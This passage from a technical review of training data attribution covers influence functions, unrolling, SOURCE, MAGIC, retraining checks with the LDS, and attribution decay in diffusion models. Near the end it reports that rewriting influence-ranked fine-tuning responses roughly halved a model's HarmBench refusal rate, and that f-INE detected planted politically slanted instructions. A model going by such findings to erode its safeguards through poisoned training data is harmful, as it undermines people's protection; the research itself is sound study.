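Linearization and solver error are mistakes in the calculation, and for most networks they were at least ten times smaller than the other parts. Warm start, proximity and non-convergence make the estimate accurate for something other than retraining. Bae and colleagues call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With $w_s$ for the finished weights, it is the $w$ that minimizes

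$$\sum_i D_i(w,w_s) \;-\; \ell(w,z) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-w_s\rVert^2$$

where $D_i$ measures how far the prediction for example $i$ has moved from the finished model's prediction. In words, one makes the finished model worse on $z$ while keeping its predictions on the training data and its weights as close as possible to what they were.

The questions have very different answers in the one-weight model, whose weight is 2.56 after two steps. Without damping, the PBRF changes the weight by −2.48. The influence function gives −1.86, three quarters of that change, the same ratio as at the minimum. Training on to convergence without the 10 moves the weight from 2.56 to 2, a change of only −0.56, because continued training with the 10 would have raised it to 4.

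Bae and colleagues compared the questions in real networks by training five networks on a tenth of the MNIST digits and removing 20 random examples one at a time. The table gives the correlation between the influence function's prediction for the test loss and the result of each procedure.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Training on from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
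| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 removals, chance can easily produce correlations of up to 0.4 in either direction, so the two retraining columns are mostly noise. The PBRF correlations are far outside that range, although the PBRF rank correlations were lower, at 0.52 for LeNet and about 0.76 for VGG13 and ResNet-20.

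Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are less fragile than their critics believe, and that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabeled examples. That is reasonable for finding suspicious data, but the PBRF is little help in working out what would have happened if the model had never seen an example.

More damping makes the solver and the straight-line approximation more accurate but widens the proximity gap. Koh and Liang had reported that LiSSA gave better results than another solver, and Bae and colleagues traced the difference to software that used different damping for the two. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) brought EK-FAC influence functions to language models with at least 810 million weights. It set each layer's damping to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. It checked its estimates against the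 PBRF, so that check does not show how well they predict retraining.

### Following the push through later steps

Unrolling drops the assumption of a minimum and follows the updates the run actually made. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference in weights at step $t$ between a run without $z$ and the original run. Both runs take a gradient step, but from slightly different weights, so their gradients differ by about $H_t\Delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss. If the batch contains $z$, the run without it also misses that example's push. Together,

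$$\Delta_{t+1} \approx (I-\eta_t H_t)\,\Delta_t + \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,g_z(t)$$

where the last term appears only when $z$ is in the batch. Applying this rule from the first step to the last gives

$$\Delta_T \approx \sum_{t:\,z\in B_t} (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\;\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,g_z(t)$$

Each later step multiplies the push by a factor, which is $1-\eta\sigma$ in a direction with curvature $\sigma$. A flat direction preserves the push, moderate upward curvature shrinks it, and downward curvature amplifies it. TracIn in effect sets every factor to 1, so it leaves out the effect of the 50 later steps in the example at the end of the previous section, where each factor is 0.9. Data value embedding, which Wang and colleagues use to study when an example matters, is based on the same product of factors.

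In the one-weight model, removing the 10 from the first step changes the weight by $0.1\times(-10)=-1$. The next step multiplies this by $1-0.1\times4=0.6$, leaving −0.6. Removing the 10 from the second step adds $0.1\times(1.6-10)=-0.84$. The total is −1.44, but the true change is −1.54. The difference of 0.1 again comes from the removed example's curvature. Without the 10, the factor would be 0.7 instead of 0.6, and the total would be −1.54.

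| Number removed | At the minimum: true change | Influence function | After two steps: true change | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +0.75 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| 2 | +0.67 | +0.50 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| 3 | +0.33 | +0.25 | −0.35 | −0.32 |
| 10 | −2.00 | −1.50 | −1.54 | −1.44 |

The signs for 1, 2 and 3 depend on when training stops. Early in the run, the weight is close to 0, so the 3 helps pull it up. At the minimum, the weight is above 3, so the 3 pulls it down.

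If the run continues to the minimum, the unrolled estimate for the 10 converges to −1.5, which matches the influence function's estimate. The factors then form the series that LiSSA sums, with the learning rate as $\alpha$. Unrolling an endless run that stays at one minimum therefore gives the same result as an influence function.

Exact unrolling needs the weights from every training step. For the GPT-2 runs of Speck and Shepard, that would mean storing 9,536 copies of 124 million weights, or about 4.7 terabytes at four bytes per weight. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) know of no exact unrolling on a network larger than the one Hara and colleagues used, which had 300,000 weights. For larger networks, Hara and colleagues unrolled only the last epoch, so they could not measure an example's effect at the start of training.

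### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

Bae, Lin and colleagues shorten the product by dividing the run into a few segments. Within a segment of $K$ steps, their method, SOURCE, uses one average Hessian $\bar H$, one average gradient $\bar g$ for the example and one average learning rate $\bar\eta$. It also treats the random variation at different steps as independent. Passing through the whole segment then multiplies an earlier push by

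$$\bar S = \exp(-\bar\eta K \bar H)$$

The pushes that the example gives within the segment add up, apart from a factor of $1/n$ for $n$ examples, to

$$\bar r = \big(I-\exp(-\bar\eta K\bar H)\big)\,\bar H^{-1}\bar g$$

Multiplying each segment's $\bar r$ by the $\bar S$ of every later segment and adding up the results gives the effect on the final weights.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a segment of 100 steps, SOURCE multiplies the gradient by almost exactly 1 in a direction with curvature 1, as the influence function does. In a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.001, the influence function multiplies the gradient by 1,000, but SOURCE multiplies it by only about 10, because 100 steps at that learning rate cannot move the weights any farther. An influence function with damping $\lambda=1/(\bar\eta K)$ behaves similarly. This gives a reason to use damping and a value for $\lambda$, which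 people otherwise have to choose by hand.

The exponential is accurate only for small steps. For the two large steps of the one-weight model, a single segment gives −1.27 and exact unrolling gives −1.44. They differ mostly because the exponential replaces the factor of 0.6 with 0.67.

Bae, Lin and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments and approximated the Hessians with EK-FAC. This method takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. They tested the method with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They removed many random subsets of the data, retrained the model without each one, and ranked the subsets by predicted and by actual result. The LDS is the correlation between the two rankings, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

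SOURCE scored higher than influence functions, TracIn and other methods in almost every test on networks with 560,000 to 120 million weights. Its advantage was clearest when the trained network was not at a minimum of the loss. For networks trained for only three epochs on partly mislabeled data, SOURCE did best and influence functions did worse than TracIn. SOURCE also did well at estimating how one dataset affected the final model when the network was then trained on another.

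Every method's scores fell sharply when the subset was a single example. SOURCE also estimates an average over random batch orders and does not use the step at which the example appeared in the run, so it suits questions about a training procedure better than questions about one run.

### MAGIC: walking the run backward

The unrolling rule runs forward from one example, so it has to start again for every example. Running it backward from the query gives the scores of all the examples at once. One starts with the query's gradient at the final weights, $v_T=g_q(T)$, and works back through the steps:

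$$\text{score of } z \text{ from step } t = \frac{\eta_t}{b}\;v_{t+1}\cdot g_z(t), \qquad v_t = (I-\eta_tH_t)\,v_{t+1}$$

Summing an example's scores over all its steps gives the same total as the forward rule. In the one-weight model, with the final weight as the outcome, $v$ is 1 at the end of the run and 0.6 one step earlier. That single pass gives all four numbers in the table's last column.

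A metagradient is the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training, in this case how much each example counts. *MAGIC* computes it exactly by differentiating the optimizer's update, so the method also works for Adam, including its running averages.

The backward pass needs the training states in reverse order. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces REPLAY, an algorithm that recreates these states instead of storing them all. REPLAY divides the run into $k$ segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then works backward from the last segment, rerunning each one and dividing it in the same way. For a run of $T$ steps, it stores about $k\log_k T$ states and takes $1+\log_k T$ times as many training steps as the original run. With 1,000 steps and $k=10$, that means about 30 stored states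 and 4,000 training steps. Recreating a state works only if training is deterministic, with the same data order and random choices.

*MAGIC* reports an LDS of 0.96 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a random 1% of the photographs removed, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA, it reports 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Unlike the earlier methods' predictions, MAGIC's were also close to the actual losses, so they did not need rescaling.

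The comparison somewhat favors MAGIC because the test repeats one run with its seed fixed, while the other methods were not designed to predict the result of a particular run. As with datamodels, the test also covers only groups of examples (500 photographs at a time on CIFAR-10), so it does not check individual scores. The predictions get worse when more data is missing, as expected from a straight-line approximation.

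MAGIC also requires a training run whose results change smoothly as examples are given more or less weight. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training routines often give infinite metagradients. Changing the routine can fix this, but the scores then apply to a model trained with the changed routine. *MAGIC* suggests training for a few hundred steps before starting the analysis, which leaves out any effect that examples had during those steps.

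### Many queries at once

Each query takes MAGIC three to five times as much computation as training the model, which is impractical for thousands of queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by mixing queries. If the backward pass starts from the sum of two queries' gradients, each example's score is the sum of its scores for those queries. One can therefore compute scores for 50 mixtures of 500 queries and approximate each query's scores by the closest combination of the 50 results. Finding that combination takes one additional forward pass per mixture.

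The SPELL method chooses the mixtures so that every query counts about equally. The table gives the LDS for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed, for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and a language model fine-tuned on short children's stories. The single-query rows show the results of using the same number of passes on individual queries instead of mixtures.

| Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | Children's stories |
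|---|---|---|
| 50, single queries | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 50, SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100, single queries | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 100, SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500, exact (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Mixing queries is clearly better than ignoring most of them, but with a tenth of the passes it scores less than half as high as the exact method. On CIFAR-10, the exact method's score is also below the 0.96 in *MAGIC*. A companion method, MAGE, recovers the table of scores with a much smaller total error, but its LDS with 100 passes on CIFAR-10 is only 0.34. The total error depends mostly on the queries with the largest scores, so a method can have a low total error and still predict the other queries badly.

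*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) describes a method that does the heavy computation before anyone has chosen a query. The method repeats training many times, each time calculating how the model would respond if the weights given to all the training examples changed together in a random direction. It keeps higher-order terms as well as the linear one. For example, removing the 10 from 1, 2, 3 and 10 changes the mean by −2. The linear term alone gives an estimate of −1.5, adding the second-order term gives −1.875, and adding the third gives −1.97.

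In principle the error can be as small as one likes, but halving it takes about four times as much computation and storage. The guarantee also requires that the higher-order terms shrink quickly, and Gunn has tested this only in a few experiments with microgpt, a very small language model.

| Method | Storage | Main cost | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Final weights and small curvature matrices for each layer | Fitting the matrices once, then computing the training examples' gradients | The change if the finished model fits the example worse but otherwise stays as it is |
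| Exact unrolling | Weights from every step | A Hessian product for every later step, repeated for each example | The effect of removal in one run, to first order |
| SOURCE | About six checkpoints | About six times an EK-FAC influence function | The average effect over random batch orders |
| MAGIC | A few dozen training states and a repeatable run | Three to five trainings per query | The effect of removal in one run, to first order, if training is smooth |
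| SPELL | As for MAGIC, plus the measured mixtures | A backward and a forward pass per mixture | An approximation of MAGIC's scores for many queries |
| Gunn's sketch | Many model-sized records | Many slower trainings before the first query | The effect of removing a small group in one run, with higher-order terms |

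## Checking estimates against retraining

Two methods can give the same example very different scores, and a score alone doesn't show whether it is right. To test the scores, researchers remove some training data, retrain the model and check whether the query's loss changes as predicted. The estimates are meant to avoid retraining for every example, so researchers check only a sample of removals, usually of whole groups.

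### The procedure

The check starts with scores from a model trained on all the data, and then has three steps:

1. Choose the subsets to remove, usually at random and without looking at the scores.
2. Retrain without each subset, keeping everything else the same.
3. Add up the scores of the removed examples to get a predicted change in the query's loss, and compare it with the actual change.

A typical check takes a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026), which compresses gradients so that influence functions need less storage, drew 100 random halves of a set of 232,585 text passages. For each half, it trained five GPT-2 models and averaged their losses, which took 500 training runs in total.

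The conditions that retraining must keep fixed depend on what the scores estimate. MAGIC scores a single run, so the retraining must repeat that run's initial weights and data order. SOURCE scores an average over runs, so the retraining should cover several seeds. The number of steps also matters, because if a run makes a fixed number of passes over the data, removing a quarter of the examples also removes a quarter of the steps, which itself changes the loss.

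The usual measure of agreement is the LDS from the previous section. Write $\tau(z,q)$ for the predicted rise in the loss on query $q$ when example $z$ is removed, and $R_1,\dots,R_M$ for the removed subsets. Then

$$\mathrm{LDS}(q) = \rho\Big(\sum_{z\in R_j}\tau(z,q),\;\; \ell(w_{D\setminus R_j},q)-\ell(w_D,q)\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation over the $M$ subsets. The software library *dattri* (2024) adds up the scores of the examples that remain instead, which comes to the same thing because the total is fixed.

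Suppose examples A, B, C and D have scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, and someone retrains the network five times, leaving out two of the four examples each time.

| Removed | Predicted change | Predicted rank | Actual change | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 2 | 0.20 | 3 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 3 | 0.30 | 2 |
| A and D | 0.3 | 4 | 0.10 | 4 |
| C and D | −0.1 | 5 | −0.05 | 5 |

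With no ties, the rank correlation is $1-6\sum d^2/(M(M^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a subset's two ranks. Two subsets are each off by one rank, so the LDS is $1-12/120=0.9$. The prediction for A and C is three times too large, but the LDS doesn't measure the size of this error because it uses only ranks.

Noise in the retraining lowers the score even for a perfect method. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) works out by how much. Let $r$ be the correlation without noise, $\lambda$ the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the data, and $K$ the number of seeds averaged for each subset. The measured correlation is then $r/\sqrt{1+\lambda/K}$. If the two variances are equal, a true correlation of 0.6 is measured as 0.42 with one seed and 0.55 with five. Two papers that average different numbers of seeds can therefore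 report different scores for equally good methods. The paper proposes estimating the noise from the differences between seeds and correcting for it, a technique that Charles Spearman published in 1904.

### Groups and single examples

A method can predict the effects of removing groups of examples well and still be wrong about most single examples. Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples whose effects simply add up. Removing any one of 100 important examples raises the query's loss by 1 unit. Removing any one of the others changes the loss by 0.03 units, up for half of them and down for the rest. A method that scores the 100 at 1 and the rest at 0 would have an LDS of about 0.95 on random halves of the training set, even though its scores wouldn't show whether any of the other 9,900 examples helps or hurts.

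Near-copies cause a different problem. When two training examples are nearly identical, giving each half the credit predicts the results of retraining on random halves of the dataset well, but it overstates the effect of removing only one of them from the full dataset.

Individual scores cannot represent some effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of data in two pairs, where a model succeeds only if it trains on at least one group from each pair. Each group has a Shapley value of ¼, so the scores predict ½ for every choice of two groups, but four of the six choices succeed and two fail. No other scores could rank all the successes above both failures, because two successful choices can together contain the same four groups as the two failures, so their scores add up to the same total.

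Checking single examples directly is hard because their effects are small. Every method's LDS fell sharply when Bae and colleagues removed only one example (see the previous section). Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this does not show that the methods fail, because removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the range of models that training can produce, so detecting any change takes many runs. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) examined how sensitive both the estimates and the leave-one-out effects are to variation between training runs. It also points out that Koh and Liang reported their comparison with retraining for only one query.

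*LoRIF* includes a check large enough to overcome much of the noise. It trained GPT-2 on 1,024 passages and retrained it without each of 50 randomly chosen passages, using 50 seeds for each training set, for a total of 2,550 runs. Removing a passage reduced its batch from eight passages to seven and left later batches unchanged. Averaged over 487 queries, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method. The scores therefore contain information about single passages, but not enough to say with confidence which of two passages mattered more. Each passage was also a much larger share of the training data than it would be in a normal run.

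### Full runs and short windows

In *MAGIC*'s own tests, the LDS was above 0.95 for an image classifier and a fine-tuned language model. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tried the method on language models that learn arithmetic from scratch. They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million weights on equal amounts of web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families:

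- worked examples, which solve a problem step by step in the same format as the test
- primitive facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176, in which no result feeds into another step
- verbal procedures, which describe the steps in English
- code traces, which carry out the steps in lines of code

The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The larger model solved all 200 add-then-multiply test problems after a third of its training, while models trained without arithmetic solved none.

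Almost 45% of the scores for the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps were not finite, because the gradient that MAGIC carries backward overflowed. Its length grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At that rate it doubles about every 150 steps and, after roughly 20,000 steps, exceeds the largest number that the usual 32-bit format can hold. Capping the gradient's length made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each figure comes from 12 removed subsets, too few to rule out a moderate correlation but enough to rule out one near 0.9.

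Scores for short stretches of training did far better. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model, trained each for another 100 steps on new data, and computed scores for those steps alone. They repeated each stretch 48 times, removing a random 1% of its 512-token blocks each time. The table shows the median over eight queries.

| Problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS | Range over queries |
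|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

These scores predict the loss on the test problems but do not directly explain how the model came to solve them, because the number of solved problems changed by only a few within a window.

The estimates failed over longer windows. For the smaller model, with 256 blocks per batch, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. The estimates were also poor with small batches, but those runs had more steps, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps. The results also depended on a small constant that keeps the derivative of Adam's update finite. The LDS was 0.96 with the constant set to one millionth. Without the constant, the scores were not finite,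 and with it set to one ten-thousandth, the model never learned arithmetic.

A window leaves out the effects of all earlier training, which can be large. In one comparison, the smaller model was pretrained on either code or web text, then trained on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. It solved 130 problems after code and 26 after web text. Scores from windows within the arithmetic phase had an LDS above 0.99 in both cases, but they could not link this difference to any pretraining text.

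### Sources of error and their remedies

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures where the errors in unrolling come from. It compares the scores with the trajectory-specific effects of single examples, so good predictions for groups cannot hide bad ones for individuals.

| Source of error | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The formula does not match the run | It assumes SGD, but the run used AdamW | Derive it from the actual optimizer, and replay the recorded batches and learning rates |
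| The formula extends a straight line | A small error at each step, carried to the end | Use a lower learning rate or follow fewer steps |
| The computer does not repeat itself exactly | Rounding, or processors that add numbers in a different order | Little can be done, but the error is usually small |

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, is a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at each step. Removing an example changes the weights and AdamW's running averages, and both changes affect later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that tracks both. It takes about three times as much memory and computation as the SGD formula. The next table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects for models trained with AdamW, at the highest and lowest of three learning rates.

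| Model and data | SGD formula, highest rate | AdamW formula, highest rate | SGD formula, lowest rate | AdamW formula, lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | 0.075 | 0.205 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.372 | 0.734 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), instructions | 0.156 | 0.276 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

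The AdamW formula did better every time, but the learning rate often mattered more than the formula. The largest relative gain was a sixfold increase for the convolutional network, and the resulting correlation was still only 0.09. Lowering the learning rate makes scores more accurate, but it also produces a different model, so it cannot help explain a model that already exists.

Errors also grew with the number of steps after the removal. Within batches from the last few steps, the formula ranked examples almost perfectly at all three learning rates. This growth in error fits the failure of the longer windows in *MathaMAGICal*, although Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC. When they used the scores to choose training data during a run, looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, and 25 steps ahead at 0.0001.

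They also estimated each score's error from the original run alone. The estimate grows with the learning rate and with how far the removal has already moved the weights. For two networks trained on digits, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors of 4,992 examples. If this correlation holds for larger models, one could identify the least reliable scores without retraining.

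### From one run to another

Scores that are almost perfect for one training run can be useless for another. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in runs that differed only in batch size, optimizer or the constant in Adam's update, and found rank correlations between runs of −0.01 to 0.09. Runs with different seeds agreed no better, and their top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance. If scores from two runs correlate at 0.05, only about a twentieth of their variation is common to both runs. One would have to average the scores from about 19 runs for the common part to make up half the variation in the average.

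Patterns by family did carry over. The table shows how often each family appeared among the most helpful and most harmful 5% of blocks when the larger model was just starting to solve problems. A value of 1 means the family's share of those blocks equals its share of the data. The last column comes from a separate experiment, which removed an eighth of the data and trained on the rest for eight epochs, with three seeds.

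| Family | Among the most helpful | Among the most harmful | Problems solved without it, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | | | 148 |

Worked examples and primitive facts are over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Their blocks change the loss a lot, but some raise it and others lower it, so the average for each family is close to zero. A family's share of the most helpful blocks therefore doesn't prove that the family helps overall. The deletion experiment measures that more directly, and it ranks the four arithmetic families in the same order as their share of the most helpful blocks. A random ordering would match 1 time in 24.

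Deleting the worked examples stopped the model from solving any problems, but this result may overstate what they teach about arithmetic. They are the only family written in the test's format, and the models depended heavily on format. Models solved up to 99% of problems written in symbols or fixed phrases, but at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English. The gain from deleting web text is also ambiguous, because the deletion raised the share of arithmetic in the training data from 50% to 57%.

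An example can also change how much outcomes vary between runs without changing their average. To find such examples, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train the model several times, add the predicted change in weights to each finished model, and compare the two sets of outcomes. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the runs disagree much more. With handwritten digits, they chose images whose removal should reduce the variance, and retraining confirmed that it did. The ordinary LDS would miss such effects because it compares averages, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions that compare the spread as well.

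In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) treat influence as a hypothesis test. They ask how easily one could tell from a measurement, such as the loss on a query, whether a model was trained with an example. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the rest. Both removals raise accuracy by the same amount on average, but the first is the better choice for someone who retrains once, and the second for someone who retrains many times and keeps the best model.

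The test can go wrong in two ways: by deciding that the example was missing when it was there, with probability $\alpha$, or that it was there when it was missing, with probability $\beta$. Panda and colleagues combine the two error rates into one number,

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If both error rates are 50%, as with guessing, $\mu$ is 0. If both are 16%, it is about 2. They argue that one number is enough because training combines many small steps, which pushes the two sets of outcomes toward bell curves.

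Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of retrainings. The f-INE algorithm instead follows one training run and uses an auxiliary model to remove shared trends. After each epoch, it compares the query's gradient with the gradients of two random batches, one that includes the example and one that doesn't. In one test, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on data that included 50 instructions with answers slanted against Joe Biden. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of these instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a variant of TracIn. Relative to their size, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less between seeds than those of LESS.

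Stable scores are useful but not necessarily accurate. The run trains on the example throughout, and differences between its epochs are used in place of differences between separate runs. Finding planted instructions shows that the ranking is useful for cleaning data, but not that $\mu$ matches what retraining with one example removed would give.

### Reweighting and rewriting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether influence functions can help change a model's behavior, in this case getting language models to decline questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They fine-tuned four models on 64,000 instructions with responses, used EK-FAC to rank the examples by predicted effect on this behavior, and took 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) from each end of the ranking. They then deleted the chosen examples, doubled their weight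 or replaced their responses, and retrained from the same starting model with the data in the same order.

Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak, unstable effects. These changes worked no better than the same changes to random examples, and sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. Changing more examples or using other weights did not help. Replacing the examples' responses with refusals worked much better. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined.

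| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Most helpful rewritten | Most harmful rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1B) | 35 | 39 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5 (2B) | 48 | 48 | 56 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 42 | 47 | 63 | 49 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 47 | 50 | 60 | 63 |

The effect grew with the number of rewritten examples, and replacing the responses with eager agreement pushed the models the other way. The models also declined more questions that they should have answered. An experiment on harmful requests gave similar results. The larger OLMo model scored 84% on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse such requests. Deleting the 1,600 most helpful examples left the score at 83%, while rewriting their responses to agree lowered it to 42%. Rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 63%.

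The influence estimates are supposed to predict the effects of reweighting, so the failure of reweighting counts against them, though some effects may have been too small to detect in these runs. The success of rewriting supports a different claim, that the ranking finds instructions where a new response has an unusually large effect. Many of the selected instructions involved unanswerable questions. But as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, a rewritten example has a different gradient, so its effect is not evidence of what the original taught the model.

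The rankings carried over between models better than the block rankings in *MathaMAGICal* did between runs. The two OLMo models shared 41.5% of their most helpful examples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Examples chosen with the smaller OLMo model were also good targets for rewriting in the other three models. The two experiments used different estimators, so the contrast is hard to interpret, but both fit the idea that the kinds of examples that matter are more stable than the individual examples.

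### Signs of an unreliable estimate

Several warning signs are visible without any retraining:

- The only evidence is that the top examples look sensible. Lee and colleagues also scored blocks by the inner product of gradients at a single checkpoint. Arithmetic came out as helpful and web text as harmful, as one would expect, but the LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21.
- The check used few subsets. With 12, two unrelated rankings have a correlation beyond 0.59 in one direction or the other about one time in 20. With 48, the same limit is about 0.29.
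- The scores depend on an arbitrary choice. When Panda and colleagues swapped the order of two images of the digit 1, several methods gave one of them a much lower score because the network saw it later.
- There is no comparison with random removal. In *LoRIF*, removing the top-ranked quarter of the passages raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 13 points. Part of that increase comes from training for a quarter fewer steps.
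- The check covered a different case, such as a shorter run, a lower learning rate or groups of examples when the claim is about one.
- The predicted effect is much smaller than the difference between two seeds. Such an estimate could be right, but confirming it might take more training runs than anyone can afford.

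## Telling apart the ways in which examples act

An accurate influence score gives the size and direction of an example's effect but not its cause. A photograph with a hundred near-copies could score near zero, and so could one of ten thousand texts that together change how a model behaves. Researchers have described at least five mechanisms by which examples act, which produce different patterns in learning records, gradients and the results of retraining.

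### Typical examples

Most examples resemble many others in the training set. Their gradients point in similar directions, so each one pushes the network toward an answer it would have learned from the rest. The network usually gets such examples right early and keeps getting them right, so their forgetting counts are low and their later gradients are small. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the effect of removing examples with a training set of many circles and few stars. A model retrained without two of the circles and one of the stars still classifies the missing circles correctly but misclassifies the missing star.

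In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) measured how replaceability grows with the size of the training set. Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. For each generated image, they worked out what the model would have produced from the same noise without one unit of the training data. A unit was a single image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. The image's counterfactual radius is the largest change caused by omitting any single unit.

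Retraining without each unit would take too long, so the researchers built ensembles that allow removal without retraining. An ensemble averages the outputs of several diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the data. To remove an image, one drops every model that trained on it. The parts overlap so that each of the other images was still used to train at least one remaining model. For example, with four models and each image in two of them, there are six possible pairs, so six images can each have a different pair. With 20 models and each image in ten, there are 184,756 combinations.

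Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images, drawn from seven datasets of digits, clothing, objects, faces and art. The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly as a power of its size. They call this attribution decay. The power law fit better when they used distances between pixels ($R^2 = 0.85$) than when they used a measure of image content ($R^2 = 0.59$). The radius also fell when the unit was a person or an artist rather than a single image.

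Similarity to a training example is weaker evidence of influence when the dataset is large, as two of the generated artworks show. The first came from an ensemble trained on 1,336 works, and the closest training image was *Man in Prayer*, a painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Leaving out all of Campin's works changed the output a lot. The second came from an ensemble trained on 50,000 works, and the closest training image was Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*. Leaving out all of Jones's works hardly changed the output.

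The decay could occur simply because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided the digits into 96 random groups and removed one group at a time, so each removal took out about 1% of the data. The radius still fell between 256 and 8,192 images, even though each group grew from about 3 images to about 85. This suggests that the model can learn from the remaining images what it would have learned from the missing ones. Dai and Gifford conjecture that training sets encode important features redundantly. If so, removing near-duplicates could make outputs easier to attribute.

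Dropping the models in an ensemble that trained on one image also drops what they learned from many other images, so the output can change even if that image did not matter. More data should also make the models in an ensemble agree more, which would shrink the radius for a different reason. As a check, Dai and Gifford retrained ordinary diffusion models without each image in turn, which took 1,282 models. The radius again shrank with more data, but they compared only training sets of 256 and 1,024 digits.

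Dai and Gifford conclude that it is practically impossible to attribute the outputs of today's diffusion models to single images, people or artists. Their trend supports this, but it describes averages. Commercial models train on up to about a billion images, and even models of that size produce a near-copy of a training image about once in a million outputs. A missing unit can also change an output when the radius is small. Of 3,731 black-and-white digits from one ensemble, only 14 stayed exactly the same whichever unit was missing.

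### Rare examples

When few other training examples resemble an example, their gradients do little to push the network toward its label. The network fits the example late, using features that few others share, and the example's gradient stays large until then. Removing the example from training changes the network's predictions for it and for closely similar examples, but little else.

Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that a network may have to memorize rare examples to do well on new data. Many datasets have a long tail, with a few common kinds of item and many rare ones. When a kind appears only once, nothing in the data shows whether the example is a one-off or belongs to a rare kind that will appear again. A network that ignores all such examples will get most new items of the rare kinds wrong.

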